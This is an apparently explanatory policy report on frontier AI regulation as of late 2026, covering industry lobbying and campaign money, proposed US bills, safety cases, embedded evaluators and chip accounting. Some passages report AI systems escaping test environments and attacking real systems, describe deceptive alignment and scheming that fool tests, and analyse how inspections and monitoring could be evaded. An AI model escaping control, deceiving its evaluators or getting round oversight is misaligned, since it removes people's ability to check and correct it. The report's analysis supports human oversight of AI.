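| Who is covered | Companies at or near the frontier | The few companies building the most powerful models, with no restrictions on open ones |

In June, Amodei asked only for a power over releases. He later went further and asked for one over training and internal use. This matters because a company can use an unreleased model to write code or design its successor, and the model can cause harm during testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

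The OpenAI memo suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anyone can calculate it, but the score depends on the text, so companies would have to agree on a common sample that no model had seen in training. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

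Amodei's plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Some critics wanted to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). The blogger thezvi supported the principles but thought a company determined to game its risk reports would probably have little difficulty doing so (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

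### Who opposes binding rules

Meta has resisted regulation more consistently than Anthropic or OpenAI. In 2024 it argued that SB 1047 would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI and set up its own political committees to support state candidates who favour lighter rules.

Amodei's June proposal would let the government reverse a release, which gives developers of open models a particular reason to worry. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve copies that thousands of people have downloaded. A recall power would therefore put more pressure on open developers to get a release right the first time, or not to release at all. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to the break-in by arguing that developers should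 solve AI safety "in the open", with wide access for people defending their systems, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

Venture capitalists own shares in many small AI companies, which could struggle with rules that a large company would find easy to follow. Andreessen Horowitz also has a large stake in OpenAI, so its interests don't always match those of the start-ups it defends.

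Companies that use AI have mostly fought other laws. A 2024 Colorado law imposed duties on businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. After business groups objected, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. A licence for frontier developers would affect these companies only indirectly, through higher prices or later releases, so their opposition to other AI laws doesn't show that they would oppose a licence.

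OpenAI still opposes some measures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* that Lehane compared backing a moratorium on data centres to voting for the Iraq war in 2002. Such a moratorium would limit how much computing power the company can buy, whatever it does about safety.

### Campaign money

American law lets groups called super PACs spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs took opposing sides on AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which investors and technology executives launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules, while Public First wants stricter oversight.

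| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48 (two races undecided) | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future won more often partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, so the totals are weak evidence of which side persuaded more voters. According to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to close general-election races.

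The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost. Legislators elsewhere might reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI law is risky, although Wiener, who wrote California's bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law, both won seats in Congress.

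Brockman's donations make OpenAI's position harder to judge. He and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI says the group is independent. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman cancelled a second $25 million gift.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A few essays could have earned Anthropic credit for supporting regulation, so the donation is stronger evidence that it wants a law, though it doesn't show why.

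### Voters and the next Congress

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would harm society more than it would help, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. In another exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That 56 percent figure probably overstates how much voters care about AI safety. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, and polls before the election found that voters didn't rank AI among their most important issues.

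Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. This makes committee hearings and House votes on AI safety more likely, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. To attract Republicans, a law would probably have to override some state rules. Amodei wants to keep such overrides to a minimum, and many Democrats would resist them. Current law doesn't require a federal licence, so opponents of one also win if no bill passes.

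Politicians don't always adopt the positions of groups that spend money to elect them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

### The eight conditions in 2026

For AI developers, a worse alternative to national regulation is more credible now than it was in 2023. State laws are multiplying, though a federal ban on superintelligence has little chance of passing while Trump is president. A company that dislikes the state laws has good reason to support a single national rule, as chemical makers did in 2016. OpenAI's promise to support state laws until Congress acts may also put pressure on Congress, because each new state law makes a national one more attractive to the rest of the industry.

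The incidents of 2026 gave developers a shared reputation to protect, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all reported that AI had escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. But AI companies compete more directly than electric utilities did in 1979, when utilities were local monopolies and gained nothing from a reactor meltdown in another state. Anthropic can hope to win customers from OpenAI after such an incident.

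Public trust affects AI developers' sales, though probably less than it affects an airline's. Someone who expects AI to harm society may still use it at work, because an AI accident usually endangers other people rather than the customer. Trust matters more to banks and hospitals that connect AI agents to their systems. It also matters to shareholders, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November.

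Anthropic and OpenAI have taken different positions on liability relief. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield developers from claims over certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that complying with a safety law should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Reactor owners would not build nuclear plants without a cap on damages, but AI companies have built frontier models without one, so legislatures have less reason to offer them a cap.

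A rule could give large developers an advantage over their rivals, which is the basis of the capture objection.

Developers want to protect their secrets and help design the rules. Both companies propose outside checks, but according to thezvi, they have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. In its memo, OpenAI asks for standards that fit "different technical approaches" and proposes a measure of capability it already uses.

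AI developers mostly have a large commercial stake in what would be regulated, as reactor owners did, because a licence would restrict their main product. There are exceptions, such as helping people make biological weapons, which earns no company much. Another is letting AI build its successor without human help. Amodei and OpenAI both say AI can't do this yet, so a ban would cost them little today. That cost could rise quickly if AI became able to do it.

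AI companies depend on the state for data centre permits, government contracts and access to chips, and the president opposes strict rules. For now, this discourages them from supporting such rules. It may also explain why companies with different views on regulation all signed the same voluntary accord.

### Is this regulatory capture?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The argument he and others make against AI rules has four premises:

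1. Safety rules have fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb and small firms cannot.
2. The rules would apply to small firms, or stop them from growing into rivals.
3. The large laboratories want the rules for this reason.
4. The public would lose more from weaker competition than it gained in safety.

Fixed compliance costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half.

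A law can exempt start-ups. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Anthropic and OpenAI both now propose rules that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. For a newcomer spending $1 billion to train a rival model, $20 million in compliance costs would add 2 percent. The cost of training already keeps out far more competitors than the rule would.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that rules applying only to frontier AI still let the leading companies set the terms for entering the market. Waiting several months for approval could hurt a newcomer more than the fee, because a newcomer may have only one product and limited cash. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could stop a model. That is a little unfair,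 since the June proposal limits their power to four risks, but it doesn't explain how a company could appeal.

The threshold for regulation also needs to be chosen carefully. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 will cost $25 million in 2028, so a threshold based on computing power would gradually reach smaller firms. A threshold based on spending would avoid that but might miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. OpenAI wants duties to depend on a model's capabilities rather than the company's size, yet it also says the duties should cover only a handful of companies and exempt open models. These aims will conflict if a small company releases an open model as capable as today's best.

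Anthropic's motive is the least certain part of the argument. The company would benefit if customers came to associate regulation with quality, and if a law made rivals pay for precautions Anthropic already takes. But some of its proposals would be an odd choice for a company mainly trying to protect its lead. If the waiting period applied only to models that greatly raise capabilities, the leading company would have to wait while the others caught up. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

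Nobody can yet judge the effect on the public, because Congress hasn't written the rule. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, critics would have to show that the companies had moved policy away from the public interest. The clearest evidence so far comes from two efforts to avoid rules, the 2025 campaign to override state laws without a federal replacement and the Illinois liability bill. The risk of capture is a good reason to write a narrow law and watch how its regulator behaves, but not to go without a law.

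### Sincere and strategic support

Vormedal and Meckling distinguish strategic from sincere support by a company's interests, not by how much it cares about safety. A company would count as a sincere supporter of licensing if it expected that licensing would ruin its competitors.

If Congress overrode state AI laws and public concern faded, a strategic supporter of a federal licence would lose interest in it, while a sincere one would keep asking for it. Anthropic supported disclosure laws before the break-ins of 2026, which suggests that it wasn't reacting only to the latest pressure. OpenAI's biggest change came within weeks of its own incident and as state laws were spreading, so strategic support explains it better. But people at OpenAI may also have changed their minds because of what their agents did, and the timing would be the same.

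If companies endorsed a specific bill before it was certain to pass, and opposed amendments that weakened it, that would be evidence that they support regulation. Nobody has published internal records from the AI companies like the oil industry documents that Drahos used. Shaunna Thomas, who runs a super PAC critical of the industry, says that OpenAI supports safety in public but lobbies against it in private. The company's comments on draft bills would be strong evidence for or against her claim.

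Voluntary sacrifices by developers are also useful evidence. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI says it paused training in September at "a real competitive cost". Both companies also had incidents to investigate and security to repair, so they might have lost some of that time anyway. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve the next one, and is asking Congress to require a wait at least four times as long. Competition can explain the difference, because a law would also make Anthropic's rivals wait. One of those rivals, Google, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

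Anthropic has said it will postpone training again in January if its safety and security work isn't good enough. The new Congress will meet the same month, and if any bill names a regulator, OpenAI will have to say which powers it would accept.

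## Licences, proof of safety and resident inspectors applied to AI

Nuclear and aviation regulators rely on measurable hazards, slow-changing designs, a small number of plants or factories, agreed standards, and their own experts. These conditions hold only in part for frontier AI.

Developers can test whether a model can break into a practice network or help with a step in making a weapon. But nobody can turn the results into a probability of disaster, as engineers try to do for reactors. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), AI developers also have no equivalent of ISO 26262, the international car industry standard that sets levels of protection for different hazards.

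AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. Boeing took half a century to reach the twelfth variant of the 737, while Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks in late 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Oversight is easier because only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. But a finished model is a set of files, so anyone who gets hold of them can copy them.

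The United States is furthest behind on expertise. Its federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the NRC's 2024 hourly rate, that would pay for

$10,000,000 / $317 ≈ 31,500 hours

of review, less than a fifth of what the NRC spent on an average reactor design certification. CAISSI also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Two former officials said that its staff now report informally to a White House office.

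*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Researchers writing about domestic safety rules were quite optimistic that governments could adapt proven methods. Those writing about an international agency like the IAEA had more doubts, largely because software is harder to monitor than uranium. Some optimism was to be expected, because Hatz included only works that set out to draw nuclear lessons and recommended something for AI.

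### Aircraft or nuclear material

Amodei compares today's most capable models to aircraft and possible later ones to nuclear material. These comparisons affect what a law would have to cover.

An aircraft is dangerous mainly when something goes wrong, so a regulator can certify it and then let airlines fly it widely. Plutonium is dangerous in the wrong hands even if nothing malfunctions, so governments also control who has it, guard it and account for it. A test before release may be enough for an AI model that resembles an aircraft, but it comes too late for one that resembles plutonium, because a thief could steal the model or an employee could misuse it before the company releases it. For a model like that, the law would also need to cover training, storage and internal use.

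The same model might help millions of programmers and also help a few people attack a power grid, so a regulator couldn't simply sort models into useful and dangerous ones.

### A bill that licenses the checkers

The most relevant American bill covers internal use as well as release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

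| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; hire an auditor every year |
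| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

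The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own plan, and the verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier's judgement addresses a weakness of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose auditors could pass a company even if its targets were unambitious.

The bill doesn't require a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model. Registration mostly means giving the government the company's name, address, owners and contacts. Verifiers need a licence, and must show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain how they will assess developers. A verifier loses its licence if the models it checked turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

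Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so competition could also reward leniency. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, and officials could order extra assessments. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct.

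The standard that verifiers would apply is also looser than the NRC's safety goals, which limit the risk to a reactor's neighbours however valuable the electricity is. Verifiers would accept a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To use invented numbers, a model that would bring $200 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion.

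A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order based on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, whereas a reactor owner has to prove the reactor is safe before operating it.

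Fines could reach $10 million a day per violation for defying an emergency order, but only $1 million a day for most other violations. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could easily afford the smaller fine for some time.

The bill's thresholds leave two gaps. A company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

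A rival bill would give the job to a government agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

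This is much closer to a licence. The NSA also has staff who can work with classified information, which Gottheimer says outside testers lack. But if the agency misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so a shortage of reviewers would lead to automatic approval. A review before release would also do little to prevent accidents during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

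Some of the works Hatz reviewed suggest combining the two approaches. Private auditors would check a company's management and security under public supervision, and a public body would run the most safety-critical tests itself. This would save scarce government experts for the work that most needs secrecy and independence.

Congress had passed neither bill by the end of November 2026, and both will lapse if it does not act before the new Congress meets in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of AI legislation in the new Congress is still unclear. Some incoming committee leaders are reportedly resisting a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

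### Vetting without published criteria

The federal government began vetting models in 2026 without waiting for a law. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on vetting in May but postponed it after several technology executives reportedly objected. He signed a narrower version on June 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), notes that the process for testing a model's hacking ability is classified and that the order doesn't define which models it covers. The order also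 states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

Dean Ball, a former White House official who worked on Trump's AI strategy, argued later that month that the order had led to compulsory licensing anyway. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, because of security fears. OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

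Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He predicted that without a standard, officials would refuse every request to release a model to the general public. Delay is expensive because developers earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market. Ball also thought that restricting access could make AI less safe, since developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model. He noted that the essay didn't represent the views of OpenAI, which had a lot to gain from faster approvals.

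In August an official said the government had completed its testing framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

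Google has released several models since then, so the government evidently doesn't block every model. But outsiders can't tell what, if anything, Google had to show, or whether the government would treat a company it disliked the same way.

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and publishing detailed hacking tests could teach attackers. But officials could still publish which models need a review, how long it takes, what dangers it covers and how to appeal, all of which reactor designers know before they apply.

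Unpredictable vetting may also make companies more willing to accept a law. Ball recalls that the cryptocurrency industry, including most of its committed libertarians, came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration used its powers against the industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe only through the act's emergency orders. A developer that supported the bill would therefore be accepting a federal power with deadlines and court review in place of an informal one without clear limits.

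### What an AI safety case would have to show

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier has to find what is wrong with a developer's safeguards, whereas a safety case would require the developer to explain why its model is safe enough. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already include safety cases in their safety policies, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have drafted examples, according to Feakins and colleagues.

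Suppose a developer claims that a model won't lead to a catastrophe. The developer first has to identify how one might happen, for example if the model helped someone make a biological weapon. The training dataset is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant biology, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. People can sometimes get around this training, so the developer adds other safeguards. It then has to describe the remaining risk, explain why the evidence supports each step, and name someone who accepts responsibility for that risk. After release, the developer has to keep checking the model.

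The argument is harder to make about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing different goals. Good test results are weak evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would also try to produce them.

A reactor's safety analysis can combine the frequency of power cuts with the failure rate of generators. AI developers lack comparable numbers. No frontier model has caused the kind of catastrophe in question, so there is no accident record, and nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a new model.

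Laboratory tests don't fill the gap. If a model refuses 10,000 dangerous requests in a row, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on similar requests is below about 0.03 percent. If users made a million such requests a year, that would still allow up to

1,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300 failures

Even this limit applies only if real requests resemble the test. An attacker looks for unusual wording that the developer didn't try, and can share whatever works. Every copy of the model will have the same weakness, much as a bad batch of fuel can disable both of a reactor's emergency generators.

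For the same reason, a test score doesn't measure how often accidents will happen. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, cut the rate of scheming (covert misbehaviour by a model) from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The drop is useful evidence that the training method worked, but it doesn't show how often the model would cause a disaster in a year of use.

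Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries may not work for AI. Their main criticism is that researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. An AI safety case should therefore also cover choices about training data and design, and continue until the developer retires the model.

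AI researchers don't agree on which hazards a safety case should cover. One influential proposal considers only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while another includes help with making weapons. A law could settle this by choosing a definition, as the FRONTIER Act does.

Their recommendation is harder to follow for AI than for aircraft engines. Engineers understand fairly well how a change of metal affects an engine's strength, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so a regulator learns less from a record of careful decisions. Feakins and colleagues provide an example of a better argument, but they haven't tested whether it would reveal dangers that present methods miss.

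They also suggest using the British test of grossly disproportionate cost, but admit that the harm from human extinction might count as infinite. If it did, no precaution could cost too much, and the test would forbid any model with even a tiny chance of causing extinction. A regulator would still have to decide how much of that risk to allow.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Evidence from inside a company could make a safety case harder to fake. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works at an AI company with access close to an employee's. The evaluator could read the logs of internal AI agents, question staff, and learn of a dangerous test while it was still running. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators but still restrict their access, according to thezvi.

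The arrangement resembles the NRC's resident inspectors, but with much less authority behind it:

| | NRC resident inspector | Embedded evaluator | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as a regular employee's | Whatever the company allows | Unredacted records, staff and systems, under security rules |
| Independence | Federal official who moves on after at most seven years | The company decides whom to admit | Needs a government licence, but the developer chooses the verifier |
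| Pay | From the government, which charges reactor owners | No American law says who pays | From the developer |
| Power to stop work | The NRC can order a shutdown | None in law | Must report imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce |

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which show how much an audit depends on access to the company. At the lowest, which they describe as the best practice in early 2026, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels. Today's evaluators can therefore help a company that wants to be safe, but they can't do the job expected of weapons inspectors, which is to detect cheating by a dishonest host.

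Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, to protect their independence. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. The paper also calls for alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. Some of its contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models. They would benefit from more demand for audits, but changing who pays would put some of their own income at risk.

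An embedded evaluator's lack of power to stop work may matter less than it seems. A resident inspector at a reactor is useful mainly because the NRC can act on the inspector's reports. The engineers who found operators asleep at Peach Bottom got results only after they went to the NRC. An embedded evaluator needs a similar authority to report to. The FRONTIER Act would create one, but only for imminent catastrophes.

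### Audits in law and the shortage of auditors

Illinois already has a law that will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. The FRONTIER Act would override it, but the Act's own yearly audits would serve much the same purpose.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. It also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Act doesn't require every developer to hire an independent auditor. The EU's voluntary code calls for outside evaluations in many cases, but exempts a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

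That exception reflects the limited capacity of outside testers and auditors. Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the capacity to replace government reviews, and Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of auditors. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier until a year after the government has licensed one that can take on a client, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified.

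The shortage is a stronger objection to auditing every AI company than to placing evaluators at a few. Placing ten evaluators at each of six developers would take only 60 people. But most people with the right skills work for AI companies or have recently left them, and a long required wait between jobs would rule many out. A regulator would probably have to offer competitive salaries, which it could fund by charging developers, as the NRC charges reactor owners. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee covers only the cost of running the register.

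## Tracking, inspection, liability and peer bodies applied to AI

A regulator can license a developer only if it knows the developer exists. A secret project would still need thousands of specialised chips, so several researchers want governments to account for AI chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a common starting point, the compute threshold, which is the amount of computing above which a country could break an agreement. Inspectors would have to check all computing above that threshold.

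### Counting chips

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid. Each is a solid object that can carry its own serial number, and few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which inspectors and cameras would watch the chip factories, and companies along the supply chain would record every transfer. Apart from clerical mistakes, a missing chip would be a real loss, whereas the records at a plant like Rokkasho can show 80 kg of plutonium missing when nobody has taken any.

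No international body keeps such a register. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but smugglers evade the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Proper records of chips would narrow that range a great deal.

The number of missing chips that would matter depends on the threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses 10²⁶ operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so a run of that size takes

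10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A patient cheat could use 8,000 chips for a year instead. Nobody can build a bomb from 2 kg of plutonium by taking four times as long.

The number of chips needed also falls as developers find more efficient ways to train. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer just below a fixed threshold could achieve what would have taken nine times as much computing at the start. The number of chips needed would fall from 32,000 to about 3,600. An equivalent change for nuclear weapons would be the plutonium needed for a bomb falling from 8 kg to less than 1 kg in two years.

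Threefold a year is close to a widely used estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year (range 1.8 to 5.3), or 8-fold over two years (range about 3 to 28). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) produced higher but broadly consistent estimates. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold without knowing how fast to lower it, and each cut would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

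A chip register also can't track a trained model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in about 27 minutes, and no chips would be missing from the register. The thief would need chips to run the copy, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Tracking a model is therefore more like tracking anthrax bacteria, which can be grown from a small sample, than tracking plutonium.

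Accounting for chips could therefore make it harder to train a frontier model in secret, but it would do little about models that are stolen or openly published. Even for secret training, *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether someone could break an agreement using consumer graphics cards, which millions of people own.

### What a laboratory would declare

Even if every chip at a site is accounted for, the chips could still be training a forbidden model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require members to accept continuous checks on how chips at declared sites are used. Inspectors could measure power use, heat and network traffic, and would probably also need tamper-proof cameras and monitoring features built into the chips. Network traffic can help reveal a large training run because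 the chips involved exchange data constantly.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter version. Inspectors would rely on remote monitoring and open only a random sample of chip racks to look for tampering. If a company had tampered with 1 percent of its racks, inspectors who checked 300 racks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one tampered rack.

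No treaty yet specifies what an AI laboratory must declare. A declaration modelled on the chemical treaty could list the laboratory's chips and their locations, every training run above the threshold, the results of tests for banned abilities, and where it stores finished models. The laboratory could reasonably keep its training data, code, customers' conversations and models' parameters confidential.

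Managed access could work much as it does at a chemical plant. If inspectors suspected that a company had secretly trained a model to design nerve agents, the company could show them its power and network records with the project names blacked out. It could then run the inspectors' questions on its own computers and let them see only whether the model had the banned ability. This would prevent the inspectors from copying the model, but they would need proof that the company had tested the right one.

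Developers often conceal how much computing they used to train a model, but that would be hard to keep secret under an agreement with a compute threshold, because it is the main thing inspectors would need to know. The chemical treaty's timetable would also have to change, because a government facing a challenge inspection may have five days before inspectors enter the site, and a company could move or delete a model in under an hour. Equipment that the company can't alter would have to keep records continuously, starting before anyone becomes suspicious.

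A false declaration may also leave out a whole site, as Iraq's did, so inspectors would have to look for undeclared data centres. A secret data centre with 32,000 H100-type chips would need about 45 megawatts of electricity, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and its substation and cooling equipment would probably be visible to satellites. One with 3,600 chips would need only 5 megawatts and would look like many ordinary data centres.

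California already requires declarations of a kind. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and they can do so confidentially, according to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check what they claim. It also says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. For now, the state's system for collecting declarations is much more developed than its system for checking them.

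### Trade limits and an international agency

Governments could pressure countries that reject inspections by refusing to sell them AI chips, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention refuse to sell certain chemicals to non-members. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a shared list of restricted countries. Countries on the list would in effect need a licence from an international authority to buy AI chips or their main components. A few governments could enforce this because the essential suppliers are in only a few countries.

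But a country could join, buy chips for several years and then leave, and the chips would keep working. A reactor, by contrast, needs new fuel every year or two. An embargo also gives China more reason to build its own chip industry. American chemical companies campaigned for their treaty partly because they would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. Nvidia, however, would lose customers if the United States joined a chip agreement that other large buyers rejected.

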